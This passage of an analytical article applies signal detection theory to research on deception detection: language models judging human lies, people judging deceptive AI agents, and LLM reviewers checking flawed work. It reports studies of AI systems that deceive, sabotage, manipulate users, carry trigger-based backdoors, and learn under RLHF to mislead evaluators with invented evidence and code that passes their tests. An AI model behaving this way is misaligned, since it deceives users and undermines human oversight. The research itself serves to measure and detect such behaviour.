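| o3 (reasoning) | 75% | 59% | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 95% | 10% | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 96% | 7% | 0.27 | 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 52% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
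| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| People, various statements | 61% | 48% | 0.23 | 0.17 |

GPT-4.1 was right only 54.5% of the time because it almost never labeled a review fake. People average about the same, 54%, but they do so because they can hardly tell lies from truths. GPT-4.1 labeled 10 of the 100 fake reviews and one of the 100 genuine ones as fake, so its results are nearly identical to those of Judge B in the opening example. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, it would have been right about 70% of the time.

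OpenAI's o3 was right 67% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1, although its d′ averaged over the study's three prompts was slightly lower (1.04 against 1.06). The difference in accuracy therefore comes from the criterion. However, a single judgment can change d′ considerably when it is calculated from such extreme rates. If GPT-4.1 had wrongly labelled one more genuine review deceptive, its d′ would have fallen from 1.04 to 0.77.

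Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models less truth-biased because the extra steps interrupt a default tendency to believe. Across their three pairs of models, each pair from the same company, the reasoning models answered "truth" 59% of the time and the non-reasoning models 71%. But the reasoning models R1 and o4-mini both answered "truth" more than 90% of the time under the neutral prompt. The paired models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

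The paper describes models as sycophantic when they have high accuracy on truths and low accuracy on lies. Sycophancy usually means agreeing with the user, but here the user expressed no opinion about the reviews. A high criterion for answering "lie" explains the pattern without sycophancy. Older models had an even higher criterion. In an earlier study by Markowitz and Hancock, whose figures Barkett and colleagues reproduce, models from the time of GPT-3.5 answered "truth" more than 99% of the time under a neutral prompt.

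### What a change of prompt does

Barkett and colleagues also tried a prompt that said the text might be deceptive, and another that said half of the texts were deceptive.

| Model and prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neutral | 53% | 14% | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "might be deceptive" | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "half are deceptive" | 74% | 48% | 0.69 | −0.30 |
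| GPT-4.1, neutral | 10% | 1% | 1.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1, "might be deceptive" | 12% | 2% | 0.88 | 1.61 |
| GPT-4.1, "half are deceptive" | 27% | 3% | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| o3, neutral | 59% | 25% | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| o3, "might be deceptive" | 75% | 26% | 1.32 | −0.02 |
| o3, "half are deceptive" | 60% | 26% | 0.90 | 0.19 |

A change in the criterion alone could explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed both more suspicious and less able to tell lies from truths when the prompt mentioned deception, if the evidence varies more among lies than among truths. In the unequal-variance model described earlier, the line through Claude's first two points has a slope of 0.56, so the lie curve is about 1.8 times as wide as the truth curve. At a false-alarm rate of 48%, this line predicts a hit rate of 74%, the same as Claude's hit rate with the third prompt. One ROC curve therefore fits all three results, so they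 can be explained without a change in Claude's ability.

The best evidence of a change in ability comes from o3, which caught 16 more lies under the second prompt with almost no extra false alarms. But the gain disappeared under the third prompt, which mentions deception just as plainly. With 100 reviews of each kind, the difference of 0.42 in d′ also has a standard error of about 0.27, so it could easily be due to chance.

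GPT-4.1 made little use of the base rate. Even when the prompt said that half of the reviews were deceptive, it called 85% of them truthful. The police officers in the confession experiment adjusted much more to the same information, and their c fell to 0.04.

Asking a model to reason before answering can also move the criterion towards "lie". In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tested models on seven sets of English and German texts. One set, DecOp, contains sincere and insincere opinions. Three others, called DEFABEL, contain arguments for claims such as "camels store water in their humps". An argument counts as deceptive if the writer does not believe the claim, even if the claim is true.

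The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did on DecOp and on the English version of DEFABEL, both with equal numbers of lies and truths.

| Prompt | DecOp d′ | DecOp c | DEFABEL d′ | DEFABEL c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.74 | 2.28 | −0.33 | 1.16 |
| Detailed | 1.17 | 0.82 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| Detailed, with reasoning first | 0.90 | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| Detailed, with similar labelled examples | 1.54 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.43 |

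On both sets, the model's response bias shifted strongly toward "lie" when it had detailed instructions or had to reason first. On DEFABEL, its d′ stayed close to zero relative to the standard error, which was more than 0.2 because the test set is small. A real gain in sensitivity is most plausible for the labelled examples, because they showed the model what lies on similar topics looked like, but that gain appeared only on DecOp.

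Some smaller models switched from truth bias to lie bias. On another set of opinions, Llama 3.1 8B called 13% of the lies and 19% of the truths deceptive when it had a detailed prompt. When told to reason first, it called 70% of the lies and 75% of the truths deceptive. Its c went from 1.01 to −0.60, while its d′ was slightly below zero both times. The model caught about five times as many lies when it reasoned first because it called more statements of both kinds deceptive, which a test using only lies would not show.

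The larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, leaned towards "truth" under every type of prompt and mostly did not swing towards "deceptive" in this way. Their overall scores were not much better than those of the smaller models. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that asking models to explain their answers did not consistently improve accuracy.

Language models may misjudge statements partly because they treat factual accuracy as evidence of honesty. Velutharambath and colleagues grouped the reasons that Mistral 7B gave for its wrong answers and found that it often did this, even though the prompt stated that intention mattered more than accuracy. For example, it judged a correct account of camels' humps to be honest, although the writer did not believe it. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but relying on factual accuracy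 would not help on DEFABEL, where a claim can be true or false whether or not the writer believes it.

### Supplying a theory of deception

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether models judge better with help from deception research. They used two fairly recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and two older ones, GPT-4o and Llama 3. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026. Each model judged 700 statements seven times, using a prompt that set out the principles of a different theory each time. It then repeated all seven rounds with prompts that also included six passages retrieved from that round's theoretical literature.

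Two of the seven theories concern the content of a statement. The verifiability approach holds that honest people give details others could check, and the details-and-complications approach predicts that honest accounts will be more detailed and less tidy. Ekman's leakage approach and the four-factor theory concern signs of emotion and mental effort. Interpersonal deception theory concerns how speakers adapt to each other, and information manipulation theory concerns how they omit, distort or obscure information. The remaining theory is truth-default theory.

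The models' overall accuracy was 54.6%, which Markowitz and Levine describe as consistent with human performance. But 59% of the statements were true, so a judge who always said "truth" would have done better. Across the theories, overall accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%, while the share of "truth" answers ranged from 32% with the verifiability approach to 88% with truth-default theory. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories gave the models a rule for deciding when they lacked evidence but did not help them find more.

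The pooled percentages are a poor test of this conclusion because the proportion of lies differed between datasets. The next table therefore covers only the three datasets with equal or nearly equal numbers of lies and truths: hotel reviews, transcripts from real trials, and descriptions of people whom the speaker liked or disliked. It combines the answers that the four models gave without the retrieved passages.

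| Theory in the prompt | Reviews d′ | Reviews c | Trials d′ | Trials c | Descriptions d′ | Descriptions c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 1.08 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.24 |
| Verifiability approach | 1.18 | 0.21 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 0.18 | −0.93 |
| Ekman's leakage approach | 1.23 | 1.14 | 0.72 | −0.28 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Four-factor theory | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.68 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
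| Interpersonal deception theory | 1.32 | 1.67 | 0.58 | −0.37 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Information manipulation theory | 1.16 | 1.66 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Truth-default theory | 1.00 | 2.31 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.35 |

The d′ values within each column are similar, except for details and complications on the trials, but the c values vary widely. On the hotel reviews, accuracy was 72% with the verifiability approach and 52% with truth-default theory. Almost all of that difference comes from the criterion, since the d′ values are 1.18 and 1.00. The table supports Markowitz and Levine's conclusion more strongly than their pooled percentages do.

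The retrieved passages did not help either. They lowered the average d′ on the hotel reviews from 1.12 to 0.92. Both versions of the prompt included a theory, so the experiment does not show how the models would have done without one.

Accuracy can be misleading when most statements are honest. In a set of 112 interviews about cheating in a trivia game, 94 were honest. The models' accuracy ranged from 29% with interpersonal deception theory to 74% with truth-default theory, but d′ was between −0.27 and 0.05 in every condition. The models could not tell the liars from the honest students, so their accuracy depended on how often they labeled an interview honest.

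The same problem affects the comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four and also the most truth-biased. Since most of the statements were true, its higher accuracy may come partly or wholly from its bias.

### How much the texts give away

A low d′ can mean that a model misses the signs of lying or that the text contains none. Training a classifier on labelled examples from the same dataset can help distinguish these explanations. Miah and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, which correctly classified 88% of the hotel reviews, 76% of the trial transcripts and 68% of the descriptions of other people. With a neutral criterion, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 2.4, 1.4 and 0.9. In Markowitz and Levine's experiment, the models averaged 1.1, 0.6 and 0.1 on texts from the same three sources. The texts therefore contain much more usable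 information than the models extracted.

That information may have little to do with lying, though. The genuine hotel reviews came from travellers and the fake ones from paid writers, so a classifier can succeed by telling the two groups apart. Its 88% is well above the 70% limit that Hartwig and Bond found for combinations of cues to deception. In the trial data, the labels depend on verdicts, which can be wrong. Some people also appear in several clips, so a classifier could learn to recognise a person or a case instead of a lie.

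The language models' training data may also have included the hotel reviews, which researchers published in 2011. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this and believe the effect is too small to matter, but they did not test that. If the models learned some of the labels in training, their d′ of about 1 on the hotel reviews overstates how well they would judge new reviews.

On DEFABEL, by contrast, even trained classifiers performed close to chance. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that people who are trying to persuade write much the same way whether or not they believe what they say. If so, no judge could do well from the text alone, and the models' d′ of about zero is not evidence that they are worse than people. The descriptions of other people are a better test, because a trained classifier performed above chance on them. On those texts, the models did no better than the human average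 for lie detection in general, and perhaps slightly worse.

### When an AI accuses someone

A model's verdict may matter most as advice to the person who makes the final decision. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to each judge ten written accounts, half of them deceptive, of events such as surgery or a car accident. Beside each account, participants saw a score supposedly produced by an AI lie detector, from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and they answered on the same scale. The researchers had generated the scores so that they were right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other.

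Participants with the better detector had an AUC of 0.76 (d′ of about 1.0), compared with 0.57 (d′ of about 0.25) for those with the worse one. Because the researchers assigned the detectors at random, the difference shows that good advice made people's judgments more sensitive. But the better detector alone had an AUC of 0.90 (d′ of about 1.8), so people lost much of the benefit by departing from its advice.

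The title refers to the finding that people's answers differed more from the AI's score when the AI was more confident, especially when it said "lie", but this does not mean confident accusations had less influence. Adding the average difference to the midpoint of each range of AI scores gives people's approximate final answers.

| AI's verdict | AI's score | Average answer, 54% accurate AI | Average answer, 89% accurate AI |
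|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, very confident | −45 | −6 | −19 |
| Lie, moderately confident | −24.5 | −3 | −10 |
| Lie, indecisive | −5 | 1 | 3 |
| Truth, indecisive | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Truth, moderately confident | 24.5 | 14 | 21 |
| Truth, very confident | 45 | 22 | 30 |

People leaned further towards "lie" when the AI was more confident of a lie, but their answers shifted less than the AI's scores did. Someone who ignored the AI would also have given answers further from its extreme scores than from its moderate ones. The slider started at 0, which may also have kept answers near the middle.

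Discounting the AI's confidence was not a mistake either, because the researchers assigned confidence at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be correct than an indecisive one. Participants lost accuracy by overturning verdicts. If they had only made the better detector's scores more or less extreme, without changing any from "lie" to "truth" or the reverse, their AUC could not have fallen below about 0.89², or 0.79. Their AUC was 0.76, so they must have reversed some verdicts.

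Participants also leaned towards belief. When the better detector was very confident, they moved to 30 on the "truth" side but only to 19 on the "lie" side. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people presume honesty and are wary of the social consequences of a false accusation. They also found that participants who thought they could outperform the AI departed from it more. Because everyone saw AI scores, the experiment can't show whether the advice made people more or less willing to accuse.

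A 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, which Loconte and colleagues summarise, included a group without AI. People were less willing to accuse others of lying without an algorithm to support them. When the algorithm predicted a lie, people who had chosen to see its prediction were more likely to follow it than those who saw it automatically. This might be because choosing to see the prediction makes people trust it more, or because those who ask for it are already more suspicious of others or more trusting of algorithms.

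## People as judges of AI honesty

When a person judges an AI system, we still need both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate to separate sensitivity from response bias, but few experiments report both. Most have people choose between two AI systems, report only overall accuracy, or count only the deceptive messages that people notice. Even so, each result narrows the possible values of d′ or c. People's sensitivity and bias also matter for automated graders, because developers often score those graders against human labels.

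### Picking the deceptive AI from a pair

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game played by visitors to an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two AI agents about an incident such as a leaked password. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but the instructions allowed one to deceive and required the other to tell the truth. After asking each agent up to four questions, the player shut down the one that seemed deceptive. Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%.

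This is a true choice from a pair, so the earlier formula applies in reverse:

d′ = √2 × z(0.566) ≈ 0.24

The players' d′ of about 0.24 matches the average in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of human lies. Their accuracy in the game was slightly above the usual 54% only because picking the liar from a pair is easier than judging a single statement. With a neutral criterion, the same players would be right about 54.7% of the time on single statements. The 95% interval for d′ runs from about 0.07 to 0.41, so the close match is partly luck. The game gives no estimate of response bias (c), because every player had to accuse exactly one agent.

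The agents' answers contained more evidence than the players used. The deceptive agent asked the player a question in return three times as often as the truthful one, and hedged in 30% of its replies, compared with 17% for the truthful agent. A statistical model that used only hedges, question marks, ellipses and reply length picked the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.98. The players had no training, whereas the model was trained on other games in which the deceptive agent was known, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the players. But the model's accuracy rules out the explanation that the two agents sounded the same.

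### What accuracy alone can show

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked online participants to judge transcripts of AI behaviour from three test sets. Individual participants were right 77.8% of the time on Hidden Agenda, 73.3% on Web of Lies and 43.8% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether AI agents secretly carry out sabotage.

The first two scores are high, but 64 of the 100 Hidden Agenda transcripts and 67 of the 100 Web of Lies transcripts were deceptive, so a participant who called everything deceptive would have scored about 64% and 67%. The lowest d′ that could produce the observed scores is about 1.4 for Hidden Agenda and 1.0 for Web of Lies, which assumes that participants used the best possible criterion for that mix of transcripts. If their criterion was worse, their true sensitivity was higher. These minimums are uncertain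 because each score comes from only 60 of the transcripts, whose mix may have been slightly different.

People therefore did much better on these transcripts than they usually do with human lies, probably because the conversations themselves contained evidence of deception. Xu and colleagues found that people caught familiar signs of social engineering in Hidden Agenda. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed obvious signs of fraud, but a language model was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine operations.

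People's 43.8% accuracy on SHADE-Arena doesn't necessarily mean that they were worse than chance at telling sabotage from honest work. If 60% of the transcripts were deceptive, a judge with no sensitivity who said "honest" 80% of the time would be right 44% of the time.

### People who are busy with something else

Most people use AI systems to get something done, not to look for deception. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) studied 150 people who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages were scripted to be manipulative, for example by flattering the user, favouring one hotel or claiming to remember the smell of a bakery. Users could flag any message they found suspicious.

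Users without any help flagged 3.7% of the manipulative messages, and 80% of all participants flagged none. Without a false-alarm rate, this hit rate does not determine d′. If users also flagged 3.7% of the ordinary messages, d′ would be 0, and if they flagged 0.5% of them, it would be about 0.8. In both cases, c would be at least 1.8, so users were very reluctant to flag anything. But users who left a message unflagged did not necessarily judge it honest. Many may never have considered the question, as in Levine's example of the research assistant who poses as a participant.

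Two of the researchers also judged a random sample of 150 messages without knowing which were scripted to be manipulative. Each identified 45 of the 51 manipulative messages and wrongly flagged 2 of the 99 ordinary ones, for a d′ of about 3.2 and a c of about 0.4. They had a list of definitions and no other task, so their scores aren't a fair estimate of what users could achieve, but they do show that people who knew what to look for could detect the manipulation.

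Some users saw a warning whenever an automated detector classified a message as suspicious. Warnings that users could dismiss reduced how often they followed manipulative recommendations from 72% to 54%, but these users flagged hardly any more messages than users without warnings. The drop could mean that they became better at recognizing bad advice or less willing to follow advice in general. To tell which, we would need to know how often they followed good recommendations. The detector also gave false alarms on about 23% of the ordinary messages in this group, so some of its warnings concerned harmless advice.

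*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports both hit and false-alarm rates, but only from comments that participants volunteered. In conversations about emotional problems, 2.5% of those who talked to a neutral AI mentioned signs of ulterior motives, compared with 8.1% and 9.7% for two manipulative AIs. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 1.7, though the differences were not statistically significant. In conversations about money, the figures were 0%, 13.2% and 28.9%. Participants mentioned manipulation more often when the advice was financial, but most still missed it or didn't mention it.

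### Which deceptive answer people would follow

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, studied what makes a deceptive answer persuasive. They asked language models to rate each of their own answers for *belief* (how likely the answer was to be correct) and *commitment* (how firmly the model could defend it if challenged). Student volunteers then read pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt, without seeing these ratings, and chose the one they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of the comparisons, they chose the answer with the higher commitment rating.

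This result doesn't measure how well people detect deception, because both answers in every pair were deceptive. Without honest answers, we can't calculate a false-alarm rate, and a volunteer who distrusted both answers still had to choose one. Putting 78% into the formula for pairs gives a distance of about 1.1 standard deviations between more and less committed deceptive answers, not between deceptive and honest ones. The result also doesn't show that commitment itself persuades people, since the more committed answers may have differed in other ways.

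Commitment could affect either sensitivity (d′) or the measured criterion (c), depending on which answers it changes. If only deceptive answers become more committed, d′ will fall. If honest answers become more committed too, c will rise, even if people keep the same threshold. On one set of test questions, asking the model Qwen3-32B to be persuasive raised its commitment about equally in deceptive and non-deceptive answers. On another set, telling it to give a false answer with maximum certainty raised its commitment to deceptive answers from 0.44 to 0.85, while its reported belief in them stayed below 0.1.

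### When wrong answers become more convincing

An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training a model could make people worse at judging its answers. The experiment used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people are likely to approve. A second program, called a reward model, usually predicts that approval during training. The models, which are small and old by 2026 standards, answered questions about long stories or wrote computer programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a story and ten minutes to check a program.

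After training, evaluators approved more of the wrong answers. The rate rose from 41% to 65% on the stories with a task-specific reward model, from 47% to 70% on the stories with a general reward model, and from 30% to 48% on programming. The evaluators may have become more willing to approve any answer, or wrong answers may have become harder to tell from correct ones. The change in the approval rate for correct answers can help distinguish these explanations.

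For the general reward model, we can estimate those approvals from the evaluators' overall error rate and the share of answers that were correct, which was about 52% before training and 50% after. Here we treat a wrong answer as the equivalent of a lie, so a positive c means a tendency to approve answers.

| | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | d′ | c | Overall errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
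| Before training | 47% | 65% | 0.46 | 0.15 | 41% |
| After training, if only the criterion had moved | 70% | 84% | 0.46 | 0.76 | 43% |
| After training, estimated from the reported errors | 70% | 74% | 0.11 | 0.58 | 48% |

If evaluators had changed only their criterion, they would also have approved many more of the correct answers, and their error rate would have risen by only about two points. It rose by more than seven, which suggests that they lost most of their sensitivity.

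These estimates are rough, because Wen and colleagues calculated the approval rates for wrong answers only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. A second calculation avoids this problem by using changes across all answers. Approving more wrong answers raises both total approvals and judging errors, while approving more correct answers raises approvals but reduces errors. The reported changes in approvals and errors can therefore be used to work out how much each kind of approval changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change in correctness for the general reward model as −1.8 points, and the other two rows assume no change. All figures are percentage points of all answers.

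| Task | Approvals | Errors | Approved and wrong | Approved and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | +7.4 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14.4 | −0.1 |

Nearly all of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, so the increase probably came from changes in the wrong answers themselves. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

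Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward arguments for being plausible but not for being correct. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%.

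Wen and colleagues defend their setup in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that shortened texts are common in training software, and that people with little time can't check long articles either. The critics did not repeat the human part of the experiment, so the original results are still evidence that people can lose sensitivity when a model learns to sound right but can't be right. However, they are weak evidence about how often normal training causes this.

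Experiments on *consultancy*, in which an AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, suggest a similar conclusion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate. Agreement must have risen more for wrong answers than for right ones, because equal percentage-point rises would have left accuracy unchanged. That could reflect lower sensitivity or a strong lean towards agreement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human errors in such experiments occur because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence, which would reduce sensitivity.

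### How AI speakers differ from human speakers

The lack of a face or voice in an AI system's text probably matters less than it seems, because people can hardly detect lies from silent video anyway. It matters more that a language model can write fluently whether or not what it writes is true. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), people who followed a simple rule could tell truthful from deceptive human statements slightly better than chance, but they did no better than chance after a language model had rewritten statements. The hedges and returned questions in the detective game show that deception can affect an AI system's style, but another model or a different prompt might not produce them.

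Experiments with AI can also have very few speakers. The 415 detective games, for example, all used one model, playing roles in three fictional stories. As with human speakers, adding more judges doesn't solve this problem, so estimating how well people detect AI deception in general would require many models and many kinds of deception.

People also have little basis for guessing how often an AI system deceives, and the rate can vary greatly between models, so a lean towards belief that makes sense with one can be a serious mistake with another. In one set of scenarios designed to put models under pressure, Asad and colleagues' automated monitor classed 11% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as deceptive, but 57% of those from GLM-4.7-Flash, although the prompt did not ask for false answers. To be right as often as possible, a person with a d′ of 0.24 should believe every answer from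 the first model. For the second, the best c is about −1.2, which means calling almost nine answers in ten deceptive.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a false answer and a dishonest one. In experiments with people, the researchers usually know that a speaker is lying because they told the speaker to lie. An AI system can give a false answer by mistake, and what it "believes" is much harder to establish. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be correct on average, as if they believed them.

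A fact-checker would correctly reject those answers as false, but might be wrong to call them dishonest. Fact-checking would also miss insincere arguments for accurate claims, like those in DEFABEL. Velutharambath and colleagues found no significant link there between deception and the usual verbal signs of lying. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged only whether answers were correct, so their d′ measures sensitivity to error, not to dishonesty. To measure sensitivity to dishonesty, an experiment would need to include honest mistakes and insincere true statements, and score people on whether they can tell them apart.

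## A controlled test of automated reviewers

Many organisations have one language model review the work of another, since models produce work faster than people can check it. The reviewing model often receives an account of how the first model reached its answer. A thorough-sounding account might lead the reviewer to accept mistakes, or give it more claims to doubt. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) and reported hit rates and false-alarm rates.

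### Nineteen restaurant recommendations

Each of the 19 tasks began with a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The reviewer saw a list of candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, and had to accept or reject the recommendation. Each task had a correct version, in which the recommended restaurant met every criterion, and a flawed version, in which it failed exactly one. The reviewer could always see the excerpt that revealed the failure. In the Nashville task, the list of candidates also revealed the error, because it showed the wrong restaurant in a higher price tier than the right one.

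The researchers varied how much checking the assistant claimed to have done. The assistant gave no account of its checking, a four-step summary, a detailed account in which it declared each criterion satisfied in turn, or a longer account in which it also claimed to have re-examined one criterion. In the flawed version, that criterion was the one the restaurant failed. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described.

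Five models acted as reviewers: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B. Each judged every version of every task three times, for a total of 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

Here a hit means rejecting a flawed recommendation and a false alarm means rejecting a correct one, so a negative c indicates a bias towards rejecting. The reviewer had to decide only whether the recommendation was right, not whether it was meant to deceive. Many of the flawed recommendations came with false claims of verification, but those claims were generated from a template.

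### More suspicion, and more rejected good work

The table gives the pooled results for the condition without labels.

| Account | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 0.80 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 0.70 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim of re-checking | 100% | 60% | 0.70 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

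Reviewers caught nearly every error despite the assistant's accounts, and for 98% of the errors they caught, they named the requirement that the restaurant failed. But they rejected far more of the correct recommendations when the assistant claimed to have checked its work. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted the reviewers' response criterion but did not change their sensitivity.

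Bias lowers accuracy much more here than it does for people judging lies, who would be almost no more accurate with a neutral criterion. With a d′ of 2.68, a reviewer with a neutral criterion would be right 91% of the time instead of 70%.

Most of the increase came from three models. From no account to the longest one, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax and from 37% to 58% for Gemma. The rates for the two Claude models rose less (22% to 30% and 26% to 37%), and those increases could easily be due to chance. The experiment tested only five models, two of them from the same company, so it can't show what makes a reviewer resistant.

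False alarms did not rise further after the detailed account, although the last account was longer. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that claims of checking matter more than length. A long account without such claims would be a better test, because the detailed account was longer than the summary and also made more of these claims.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found a similar increase in false alarms after a different change. Models reviewing code rejected correct programs more often when the prompt also asked them to explain their verdict and propose a fix.

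### What the labels changed

Labelling the excerpts cut false alarms considerably. With the longest account, they fell from 96% to 65% for Qwen, from 75% to 54% for MiniMax and from 58% to 30% for Gemma. Even with labels, longer accounts led to more false alarms from all three models. Gemma's rose from 5% with no account to 30% with the longest, and Qwen's from 25% to 65%.

The reviewers' stated reasons suggest why labels helped. Two language models sorted the reasons given for all 934 false alarms and agreed fairly well with two people who sorted a sample of 103. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons were that the reviewer could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described, a complaint that disappeared with labels.

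False alarms fell by less than that, from 592 to 342, or 42%. Meanwhile, rejections because no excerpt confirmed some criterion rose from about 60 to about 170. Some of the recommendations that reviewers had rejected for lack of labels would probably have been rejected anyway, for a different stated reason.

Chen and colleagues describe the effect of labels as a change in the criterion, but labels probably improved sensitivity too. The false-alarm rate across all accounts averaged 52% without labels and 30% with them. If only the criterion had moved, reviewers with labels would have missed roughly 30 of about 1,140 flawed recommendations, but the published hit rates imply that they missed none. We would expect labels to improve sensitivity, because they give the reviewer additional information about the evidence.

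### Four extra hits

The effect of the accounts is harder to interpret. The reported d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68, even though false alarms rose by 21 percentage points. The hit rate must therefore also have risen, but it was already close to 100%.

In the condition without labels, the reviewers together judged about 285 flawed recommendations at each level of account. They caught 281 with no account and all 285 with the longest one. Chen and colleagues corrected for extreme rates by adding 0.5 to the hits and 1 to the total. With this correction, the hit rates are 281.5/286 and 285.5/286, or 98.4% and 99.8%. These rates are close, but their z-scores are 2.15 and 2.92.

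| | Hits | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No account | 281 | 2.15 | −0.27 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Longest account, as observed | 285 | 2.92 | 0.24 | 2.68 | −1.58 |
| Longest account, if hits had stayed at 281 | 281 | 2.15 | 0.24 | 1.91 | −1.20 |

The four extra hits add 0.77 to d′, more than offsetting the 0.51 lost to nearly 60 extra false alarms. Without those four hits, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9, and the experiment would have seemed to show that long accounts make reviewers worse at telling good work from bad.

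As with perfect scores on short tests, the value of 2.92 depends partly on the number of judgments. A perfect score on 57 flawed recommendations would have given a z-score of only 2.38. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had the same problem with a multiple-choice test that one model answered with 97.5% accuracy. At that level, small differences in accuracy produce large differences in d′.

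Most of the extra hits came from one model, Gemma. Its reported c and false-alarm rate imply that it missed three of 57 errors with no account and none with the longest account. Because each model judged every version three times, those three misses may all involve the same restaurant. If we calculate d′ separately for each of the five models, the average falls from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

Qwen's results show most clearly how little a perfect hit rate reveals. It caught all 57 errors with no account and with the longest one, but its false alarms rose from 33 to 55 out of 57. By the usual formula, its d′ fell from 2.2 to 0.7, although Chen and colleagues write that d′ did not collapse.

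Yet Qwen's real sensitivity may not have changed, because the correction used here could account for the entire apparent fall in d′. At Qwen's false-alarm rate, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.2 would miss about one error in 30,000, and a reviewer with a d′ of 0.9 would miss about one in 300. Either would probably catch all 57 errors. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) found in simulations that this correction always underestimates d′, and does so more severely when the judge's threshold is very low.

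Some of the evidence does favour Chen and colleagues' interpretation. The reviewers missed only seven errors in the experiment, all with no account or the short summary. If longer accounts made reviewers more willing to reject, we would expect fewer misses with those accounts. Reviewers also named the right criterion in about 98% of their hits at every level, so they were still finding the actual errors rather than rejecting at random.

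Seven misses, some of them probably repeats of the same task, are too few to establish that sensitivity stayed the same. Even if all the judgments were independent, zero misses in 285 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.3%, and at that rate d′ would be about 2.0. The criterion very probably moved, but sensitivity may also have fallen by half a point, or not at all.

### Harder errors

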